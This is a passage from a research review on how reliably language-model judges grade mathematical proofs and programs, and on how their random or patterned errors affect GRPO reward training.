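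Stephan and colleagues also found that solutions to harder problems are harder to judge. Llama 3.1 70B judged 90% of the solution pairs correctly on GSM8K but only 61% on competition problems. Part of that drop probably occurs because both solutions are wrong more often on hard problems. The best judges did worst on such pairs, while they recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were correct.

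The policy's strength mainly affected how often judges accepted wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. A policy that improves during training may therefore become harder to grade even if the judge stays the same.

One of the paper's examples shows why. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Since 2 is the only even prime, the sum is even if both choose odd primes (25/36) or both choose 2 (1/36), so the answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then also counted the case where the sum is odd and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, pointed out the contradiction and calculated 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case where both choose 2, but did everything else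 correctly and answered 25/36. The same judge repeated GPT-4o's reasoning, including the mistake, and accepted the solution. The judge was able to solve the problem, but didn't do so when the solution it was grading was coherent.

Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-4.1-mini search wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing answers. The stronger the policy, the fewer of its wrong solutions had these surface errors.

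Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the effect somewhat. The comparison used only problems on which every policy had at least one solution marked wrong, and a problem with a wrong key nearly always meets that condition. A strong policy is more likely to give the true answer to such a problem, and a judge that correctly accepts it is counted as making a false positive. But key errors are probably too rare to explain most of the rise from 32% to 83%.

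Judges in Stephan and colleagues' experiments also favoured stronger policies. When only one of two solutions was correct, accuracy approached 100% for some judges if the stronger policy had written the correct one, but was often below 20% if the weaker policy had. The researchers could predict 70–75% of verdicts from stylistic features such as sequences of parts of speech. This doesn't prove that judges rely on style, because style also helps to identify the stronger policy, which is usually right.

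The effect of a judge's own solving ability on its grading depended on how hard the problems were. On problems of medium difficulty, judges' balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the share of problems they could solve (correlation above 0.9). On hard problems, balanced accuracy levelled off. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7, or a J of 0.4. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1.

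Most of these judges wrote only a short explanation before their verdict. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that reason at length before giving a verdict. The reasoning versions rejected more wrong solutions on easier problems, but they were still worse at detecting errors by strong policies than by weak ones.

### Where a larger judge adds little

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters. They measured each judge's *gain*, the share of correct solutions among those it accepts minus the share among all the policy's solutions. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard problems, and with strong policies. Neither judge helped much in these cases, though a developer could save money by using the smaller one. On the easy and hard problems, both judges improved the share of correct solutions by 10 percentage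 points or less, because easy problems leave few errors to remove and both judges are unreliable on hard ones.

GPT-4o helped most when the models it judged were of low to medium strength. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points before GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions and by 2.5 points afterward. On the same problems, filtering raised the small Qwen3-4B's score from 93.8% to 95.4%, about the same as GPT-4o's own 95.2%. GPT-4o wrote 60% less text when judging a solution than when producing one, which supports the idea that checking can take less computation than solving.

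Judges of any size may struggle to notice a missing step. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) deleted a required calculation from worked solutions and asked judges whether the answer still followed. A judge with 26 billion parameters passed 95.3% of the damaged solutions, one with 7 billion passed 92.0%, and the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B passed 78.0%. The largest judge did flag 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact, so it wasn't approving everything. A judge can only notice a missing step by reconstructing the argument, whereas an invented fact appears in the text.

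### Questions the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether judges need to be able to solve the questions they grade. They collected 1,200 responses to 200 questions, 160 about business and finance and 40 about mathematics and reasoning. Three human analysts graded each response. The researchers then split each judge's verdicts by whether its own answer to the question was correct. The table gives the judges' agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

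| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Four of the five judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions that the judges themselves had answered wrongly. Giving the judges a human-written reference restored their agreement on the same questions, so the drop can't be mainly because those questions were harder for the analysts to grade, though they may have been.

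A correct reference can therefore make up for a judge's lack of strength. Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference reached an overall kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o without one. GPT-4o's own answers were a poor substitute for human ones. In a separate test, GPT-4o picked the correct response from a pair, using its own answer as the reference. Its kappa was 0.78 when that answer was right and 0.14 when it was wrong, below the 0.28 it reached on the same questions with no reference. Most of the questions were about finance, so the exact figures may not carry over to mathematics, but the pattern matches GPT-4o's mistake with Alice and Bob's bags.

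### A strong judge over a weak policy

Judging should be easiest when the judge is strong and the policy is weak, if weak policies make obvious mistakes and strong judges can solve the problems. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this. Policies with 4 to 12 billion parameters wrote four solutions to each problem. If the answers differed, a judge chose among them without seeing how many solutions supported each answer. The judge was either the policy itself or gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 117 billion parameters. In one version, the judge could reason freely, and in the other it had to fill in a checklist, quoting the facts each solution relied on and stating whether its conditions held. The table gives the percentage of problems with a correct final choice. JEEBench consists of questions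 from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the four answers | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Policy as judge, checklist | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, checklist | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, free reasoning | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Best possible choice | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

gpt-oss-120b came close to the best possible choice when it could reason freely. The policies judging their own answers did worse than counting votes would have.

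The paper explains this with a *likelihood ratio*, the judge's acceptance rate for correct solutions divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. On the GSM8K problems used for development, an answer that appeared in three of the four solutions was right 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5 to 1), and an answer that appeared in one was right 9.7% of the time (about 0.11 to 1). Choosing the lone answer over the majority is therefore justified only if the judge's acceptance raises the lone answer's odds more than 32-fold. When the policies acted as their own judges on GSM8K, their likelihood ratio was only 1.6, while gpt-oss-120b's was 47.5. Most disagreements were split more evenly than three to one and needed much weaker evidence.

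The judge also became stricter as problems got harder. With the checklist, gpt-oss-120b accepted at most 5.2% of wrong solutions on each of the three sets, but its acceptance of correct ones fell from 86.7% on GSM8K to 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on JEEBench. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that harder problems mainly lead judges to reject more correct solutions. The checklist made this worse, though, because the same judge accepted many more correct solutions when it could reason freely.

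These results depend on a judge, gpt-oss-120b, that could probably solve most of the problems. Half of the problems were altered versions of existing ones, and the researchers kept an altered problem only if gpt-oss-120b had solved it. On the unaltered half, free reasoning still beat the vote by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 percentage points, but the researchers didn't measure how well the judge would have answered those problems itself. The judge also differed from the policies in size, family and reasoning training, so the study doesn't show which of these differences made it a better judge.

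On 58% of JEEBench problems, none of the policy's four solutions was correct, so no judge could have picked a correct one. When all four solutions agreed, the researchers skipped the judge, and 46.2% of those unanimous JEEBench answers were wrong.

If a problem is also hard for the judge and the policy is weak, the judge's acceptance can be very weak evidence that a solution is correct, because so few of the policy's solutions are. Suppose the policy is right 10% of the time, and the judge accepts 65% of correct solutions and 35% of wrong ones. That is a balanced accuracy of 65%, roughly what Zhou and colleagues found on hard mathematics problems. Only 17% of the accepted solutions would be correct.

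The same gpt-oss-120b was a poor judge of the borderline university-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. Judging a proof is a different task from choosing among answers, but gpt-oss-120b was also weak at writing proofs in that benchmark. Kong and colleagues had the models write proofs for a separate set of 245 problems, then graded those proofs with their trained judge.

| Model | Score on undergraduate problems | Score on doctoral-level problems | J as a judge |
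|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 48.9 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 33.5 | 0.47 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 16.7 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 0.34 |

The best solver was also the best judge, but the other models did not rank in the same order on both tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same J as gpt-oss-120b, despite an undergraduate score nearly three times as high. Intern-S2 also had the same J, with less than a third of gpt-oss-120b's parameters, even though the researchers had used Intern-S2 to pick out borderline proofs. Across all 11 models and settings, the correlation between the undergraduate score and J was about 0.45.

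Claude's low J may partly reflect leniency, and a stricter prompt might have raised J. A single pair of acceptance rates can't show whether a judge fails to detect the faults or detects them and accepts the work anyway.

How closely the judge is related to the policy matters, as well as how strong each one is. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Better solvers were generally more accurate judges, but they were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Judges accepted more wrong answers the more closely the policy's solutions resembled their own. A larger model from the policy's own family may therefore be a worse judge than its size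 suggests.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) reports contrasting results for two pairs of models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answers it accepted were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest. The paper attributes this to the weaker model challenging answers it partly understood and accepting those it couldn't evaluate. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged GPT-5.5, the accepted answers were 27.9 points more accurate than the rest. Gemini was the weaker solver on Kong and colleagues' proof problems, so a judge doesn't always have to outperform the model it judges to be useful. The Claude models share a family and the other two don't, so the contrast may be due as much to family as to strength.

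## The errors judges pass

A judge that accepts a wrong proof may have missed the mistake, or found it and accepted the proof anyway. The comments judges write with their verdicts help show which happened. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) read such comments on olympiad proofs. In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared judges' comments on university-level proofs with those of experts. The mistakes these papers describe fall into four main types, though the examples don't show how common each type is.

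### Four ways to accept a wrong proof

Sometimes the judge repeats the faulty step and approves it. Naik and colleagues saw gpt-oss-120b do this when it graded an olympiad proof that combined inequalities invalidly. A simple version of the mistake is to subtract one inequality from another. Both 1 < 2 and 0 < 5 are true, but subtracting the second from the first gives 1 < −3. The model caught the error in the olympiad proof when a different prompt told it to identify the premises of each step and check that the conclusion followed, so it had been capable of doing so all along.

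Judges also pass solutions that rely on false facts. One algebra problem in *QEDBench* asks for a proof of a false statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gave a proof that claimed the polynomials in two variables *x* and *y* form a principal ideal domain. In such a system, two elements with no common factor can always be combined to give 1, so there would be polynomials *a* and *b* with *ax* + *by* = 1. That is impossible because *ax* + *by* is 0 when *x* and *y* are both 0. The expert gave this solution a zero. Nearly every judge gave 0.9 out of 1 to solutions that relied on invented facts of this kind.

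In the second type, the judge supplies an argument that the proof lacks. For example, a proof that *n*³ − *n* is always divisible by 6 might factor it as (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), state that at least one of the factors is even, and stop there. A judge may fill in the missing step, that one of the factors must also be divisible by 3, and grade the proof as if the step were there. When an olympiad proof left out part of a case analysis, gpt-oss-120b invented the missing justification and accepted the proof.

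*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports 13 errors by an automatic verifier, 10 of which were acceptances of wrong solutions. Most of the solutions involved used a technique that could plausibly have led to a proof if completed. Every proof leaves something out, so a judge has to fill in some steps, and it is hard to know when a gap is too large. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts makes use of this gap-filling by telling the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed real repairs. With this prompt, gpt-oss-120b reported the incomplete case analysis.

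A judge can also describe a fatal flaw and still give a generous mark. One *QEDBench* problem is to find a function *g* such that the integral of |*g*|^*p* is finite for one given exponent *p* but infinite for every other. In one solution, the integral was also finite for all smaller exponents. GPT-5.2 Pro pointed this out and still awarded 0.5. Experts gave two failed attempts at the same problem 0 and 0.25. GPT-5.2 Pro also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to some submissions that contained only the problem statement and an error message. These marks are too low to count as passes, but they would inflate an average or a reward based on them.

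Some judges detect a flaw but underestimate how serious it is. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* examined 50 solutions on which at least two runs of its grader differed from the experts' mark by two points or more. When a proof depended on a false general claim, the grader often treated the claim as unjustified rather than false and gave partial credit, even though the error invalidated the whole proof.

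The way Gonzalez and colleagues asked for marks may have contributed to the problem. Each judge first had to return only a number, and a second prompt then showed it that number and asked for a justification, so a judge could discover the flaw after committing to a mark. The researchers often found the same mismatch in runs where judges could write their analysis first, so the procedure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Experts' marks sometimes contradict their comments too. One wrote "The solution is wrong" about an attempt at a Venn diagram problem and gave it 0.75.

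In the fourth type, the judge overlooks a missing hypothesis. A *plane graph* is a network drawn without crossings, and its *dual* has a point for each region of the drawing and a line across each edge. The dual has as many regions as the original has points only if the original is connected. For example, a graph made of two separate triangles has six points, but its dual has five regions. All five solver models ignored this condition, and the expert gave each solution 0.5. A Claude judge gave one solution 0.9 and praised its construction as mathematically sound.

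Judges also pass proofs that use a theorem without meeting its conditions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested judges on 21 AI-written proofs of research problems, 10 of them flawed. GPT-5.4 accepted an average of 2.3 of the flawed proofs. The ones it missed presented incorrect mathematics in a rigorous-looking format, in specialist areas where the model's knowledge was weak.

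Missing arguments and bad inferences appear to make up most of the errors that both strong and weak judges miss. In Kong and colleagues' tests, errors of reasoning and structure were nearly as common among the invalid proofs accepted by Intern-S2 (84%) as among those accepted by the much stronger GPT-5.5. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's own 94 failed proofs had structural errors, yet it passed 25 proofs that had them. However, the proofs it judged came from many models and may have contained more structural errors than its own.

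### Seven judges on university-level proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues collected 272 problems from ten fields, at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A mark of at least 0.9, which allows for one small oversight, counted as a pass. Seven judge models then marked the proofs, using a rubric for each problem.

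The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate with 72.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 Pro with 74.1%. But DeepSeek-V3's rate was close partly because its errors offset each other. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro distinguished sound proofs from flawed ones slightly better, with a Youden index (J) of 0.53 compared with 0.48.

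The researchers tested some other explanations for the generous marks. Judges favoured their own model family by at most 0.03 points after allowing for proof quality. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical notation, but density accounted for less than 3% of the variation in marks (correlations of about 0.16 and 0.17). Asking for a pass or fail instead did not make the lenient judges stricter.

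The judges inflated marks most in discrete mathematics. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 above the experts' on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 marked about 0.15 below the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial arguments that look rigorous and penalise complex analysis proofs for omitting routine steps, which experts allow.

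A simpler possibility is that the differences between fields depend more on the proofs than on how well the judges understand each field. The solvers were also weakest in discrete mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every problem in differential equations, but only 27.3% in combinatorics and 15.8% in graph theory. Suppose a judge passes 90% of sound proofs and 40% of flawed ones in every field. Where 30% of the proofs are sound, it will pass 55% of all proofs, which looks very lenient. Where 95% are sound, it will pass 87.5%, which looks harsh. Separate error rates for each field would help to settle this.

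*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) provides a little more evidence, from graph theory. GPT-4o, an older judge, accepted 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs of 11 graduate-level problems, while three experts accepted 12% on average, a difference of fewer than two proofs. GPT-4o was stricter than the experts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. These answers averaged 7,600 words, and GPT-4o accepted none of them, while the experts accepted 18%.

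### Why a stricter rubric did not cure leniency

Gonzalez and colleagues gave the judges two rubrics for each problem. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems and lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric also penalises a solution for using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics, and the experts revised them. The table shows how three judges did with each type of rubric.

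| Judge | Rubric | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Expert | 38.0% | 91.3% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Course-specific | 34.4% | 89.0% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Expert | 39.6% | 87.7% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Course-specific | 35.1% | 83.9% | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Expert | 74.8% | 97.5% | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Course-specific | 72.1% | 96.6% | 0.25 |

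(The figures of 91.3% and 97.5% follow from the judges' overall pass rates.)

The stricter rubric made Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 pass slightly fewer proofs, both flawed and sound. J hardly changed, so the judges did not get noticeably better at finding errors. Each still passed about 40% of the flawed proofs.

The researchers call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that a judge's own idea of a good proof largely overrides its instructions. They also cite a fall in GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts, from 0.69 to 0.67, under the stricter, course-specific rubric. That evidence is weak because the experts marked only with the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course-specific rubric perfectly would also have agreed with them less.

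The added rule is also a poor test of whether instructions can reduce leniency. It restricts which theorems a proof may use, so it doesn't help a judge notice a missing case in an elementary argument. More specific guidance can help, as the marking schemes in ProofBench did.

### What strictness costs

Naik and colleagues changed the instructions more directly. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on three sets of olympiad proofs, with no marking scheme or reference solution. On the two sets with marks from 0 to 7, they counted only a 7 as correct. They call a flawed proof that the judge accepts a "false negative" and a correct proof that it rejects a "false positive". This report uses the two terms the other way round, including for the results below.

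Balanced accuracy, averaged over the prompts and datasets, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which corresponds to a J of 0.53 to 0.75. The smaller models did worse than the frontier models mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false positive rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, but their false negative rate was only 1.1 points higher.

The smaller models were also less consistent. The researchers ran each judge three times on every proof and measured how often all three verdicts agreed. The smaller models trailed the frontier models by up to about 25 points, and the most consistent of them was 7.6 points behind the least consistent frontier model.

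The strictest of the three prompts made judges check each proof step by step. It brought false positives close to zero for most judges, but they rejected so many correct proofs that balanced accuracy fell, by as much as 27.3% for GPT-5.2. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge checking one step at a time may miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent inconsistency.

Sun's small study shows the same trade-off. Its agent expands every step of a proof and records the source and conditions of every outside theorem. The agent rejected all 10 flawed proofs, but also 3 of the 11 valid ones. Two of those three valid proofs treated certain matrix entries as nonzero, although the stated conditions allowed zeros. Experts accepted this because such entries are normally positive in that field, so whether the proofs lacked a hypothesis depends on what the reader takes for granted. A simpler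 method that checked one sentence at a time accepted one flawed proof and rejected two valid ones, so both methods were right on 18 of 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked only to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, but Sun suspects that its training data included published discussion of these problems.

Models that are better at writing proofs also tend to be stricter judges. On 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found that models that were better at proving the theorems tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) and accept fewer valid ones (−0.49).

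Training can reduce both of a judge's errors at once, as Kong and colleagues found with their own judge. Adding more expert-marked proofs, most of them invalid, to the training data raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 72.1% to 79.8%, but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 66.1% to 56.8%. J fell from 0.38 to 0.37. After they also added repaired proofs as examples of correct work, the judge accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones, for a J of 0.58.

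### Twelve prompts and a vote

Naik and colleagues tested whether small models could find the errors they were passing. They took 140 flawed olympiad proofs and had GPT-5 Mini identify the error in each, using the reference solution and marking scheme. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, then wrote and revised prompts for gpt-oss-120b until nearly every error had at least one prompt that exposed it. The final 12 prompts took different approaches, such as looking for false lemmas, unjustified claims or conclusions that don't follow. Using all 12, gpt-oss-120b found all but 3 of the 140 errors. With the best single prompt, which told it to assume the proof was wrong, it found 108.

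This shows that gpt-oss-120b can find most of these errors when a prompt directs it toward them. It doesn't show that the 12 prompts together would make a usable judge. The researchers searched for prompts and counted the errors found on the same 140 proofs, and they counted an error as found if any one prompt caught it. A judge that rejected a proof whenever one prompt raised an objection would also reject many correct proofs. If each prompt independently rejected 15% of correct proofs, only 14% of correct proofs would pass all 12. Real prompts overlap more in which proofs they reject, but some of these wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs on their own.

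The researchers therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts that would also accept correct proofs. The resulting method calls the judge 12 times, five times with the same general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. It accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. Although the search used only gpt-oss-120b, the method also helped the other small models. On ProofBench, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%.

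Running the best single prompt 12 times and taking a vote worked less well than using varied prompts, even when the researchers chose the best voting threshold afterwards. Combining all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. This fits the earlier evidence that asking a judge a different question can sometimes correct a mistake it makes every time it is asked the same one.

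On a set of 1,000 olympiad proofs, which included the 200 used in the search, gpt-oss-120b with the voting method accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. GPT-5.2 accepted 5% of the flawed proofs but rejected more of the correct ones. The stricter judge is probably the better choice for a policy that rarely writes correct proofs. If 10% of the policy's proofs were correct, about 59% of the proofs accepted by the voting method would be wrong.

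## What random and patterned grading errors do to training

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, its errors change what the policy learns. How much harm they do depends on whether they are random or patterned. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the solution is correct, and not on the problem, the method or the wording. Real judges don't err this way, but the random case is mathematically simple and gives a baseline for patterned errors.

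### How the group average removes part of the error

Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability *s*. The judge accepts a correct solution with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *f*, so its Youden index is J = *a* − *f*. In a large group, the average score that GRPO subtracts is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*f* = *f* + *s*J.

A correct solution scores *a* on average, and subtracting the group average, *f* + *s*J, leaves *a* − *f* − *s*J = (1 − *s*)J. A wrong solution scores *f* on average, so the same subtraction leaves −*s*J. A perfect judge has J = 1, which makes these values 1 − *s* and −*s*. The imperfect judge therefore produces the same signal multiplied by J.

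The earlier judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. On a problem that the policy solves 30% of the time, the average score is 0.425. Subtracting this average leaves correct solutions with +0.525 on average and wrong ones with −0.225. A perfect judge would give +0.7 and −0.3, so the judge's errors multiply both values by 0.75. The 20% acceptance rate works like a flat bonus for every solution, which the subtraction removes. It does harm only by reducing the difference between *a* and *f*.

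GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ = √(*m*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the group's average score. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong solutions is therefore J/σ. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) both derive this result.

Since σ depends on how often the judge accepts solutions, training can proceed at different speeds under two judges with the same J. For example, a strict judge that accepts 30% of correct solutions and no wrong ones has a J of 0.3, as does a lenient judge that accepts every correct solution and 70% of wrong ones. The table gives the gap J/σ for each.

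| Share of solutions that are correct | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.68 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 1.76 | 3.33 |

The strict judge gives a stronger signal than the lenient one on problems the policy rarely solves, and a weaker signal on easy problems. The formula assumes large groups, for which the strict judge's signal on hard problems is 2.6 times as strong as the lenient judge's. With groups of eight solutions, it is only about 1.3 times as strong. When 10% of the policy's solutions are correct, the strict judge rejects all eight in 78% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

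### Slower learning or a worse result

Training makes correct solutions more common when J is positive and wrong solutions more common when it is negative. When J is zero, the policy drifts. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO in groups of eight. They checked each program with unit tests and reversed some verdicts at random to simulate judges with chosen error rates. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

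| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 matched the prediction, but the collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than such a small value would suggest. The researchers think failing models may have written longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero. This would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

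The two judges with a J of 0.3 are the strict and lenient judges from the earlier table, and the lenient one did worse. The division by σ explains this better than the result Rad and colleagues connect it to, which concerns how fast the last errors disappear late in training. That result would favour the lenient judge, because it has no false negatives. Dividing by σ makes false positives do more harm when a policy solves few of its problems, as this one did. The same reasoning implies that false negatives should do more harm once a policy is right most of the time, but the experiment did not test this.

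The question in the paper's title is whether random errors change only the rate of learning or also its fate, meaning the final accuracy. In the theory, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect judge, though a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. The experiment can't confirm this, because it ended while the policies still differed considerably in accuracy.

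The prediction also fails for a common version of GRPO. Many developers keep training stable by adding a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving away from the untrained model. The policy then settles where this penalty balances the push from the judge's rewards, which is weaker when J is smaller. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors then lower the final accuracy however long training lasts, though the policy still ends up better than it started if J is positive. They also propose estimating a judge's error rates on labelled solutions and using them to correct the advantages, which raised accuracy on mathematics by up to 6.7 percentage points over uncorrected training.

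### What holds across studies

Gupta and Joshi's survey mainly concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cover, Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions, which gives an average J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. When they reversed 50% of the verdicts, which makes J zero, the model failed to learn.

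Other results fit the theory less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on only 30% of the questions, a J of 0.4. The damage also depends on whether errors affect whole groups or single solutions. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 percentage points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. This is probably because reversing one verdict in a group of eight wrong solutions gives that solution a very large advantage, whereas reversing all eight gives them equal rewards, so the group contributes nothing to training.

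Yan and colleagues found that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. On an even mix of correct and wrong solutions, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, so random errors at that rate should only have slowed the policy's improvement. The most likely reason is that the less accurate judges' errors were not random.

Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though J was zero. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The training software's limits on each update may have strengthened habits that the Qwen model already had. The model may also have seen the test problems before, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta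 and Joshi regard the cause as an open question. The uncertainty affects much of the evidence, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. A small gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the judge.

The survey also reports that some researchers tell developers to avoid false positives above all, while others tell them to maximise J. These aims conflict less than they seem to when problems are hard, because if two judges have equal J, the one with fewer false positives gives the stronger signal. They diverge when the policy is already good.

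### A test with errors that repeat

Test suites for programs make patterned errors. A suite that lacks the test to expose a wrong program will accept that program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what this does to training, and chose the main comparison and its pass mark before collecting any data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks. Five runs used the original tests as the reward (about three per task), and five used a newer set of about 105 per task.

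After 400 steps, the weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points but done little harm to the model's skill. On 292 other tasks, models trained with the newer tests had a pass rate only 0.2 points higher than those trained with the weak tests. The upper confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, half the largest loss Zhang had set as acceptable.

About 15% of the programs that the weak tests accepted failed the newer, stronger tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that 48% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Many of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits, so even the stronger tests were an imperfect standard of correctness.

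On average, the weak tests still accepted correct programs at a higher rate than wrong ones, so J was positive, and in theory training should not have made the accepted wrong programs more common. As predicted, their share stayed flat in the Qwen model and a Llama model and fell slightly in a DeepSeek model. Runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models showed no growth either, although a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs. The theory also predicts that wrong solutions eventually disappear, but two of the three models showed no sign of this.

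A positive average can also hide tasks on which the tests rewarded the wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the newer tests, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed those tests. Zhang found that the untrained models already made the characteristic mistakes in these programs, and concludes that training selected existing errors instead of teaching new ones. That is reassuring for small models, short programs and a fixed set of tests, but a policy has many more ways to get a wrong proof accepted when a language model reads the proofs.

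### The assumption that error rates stay fixed

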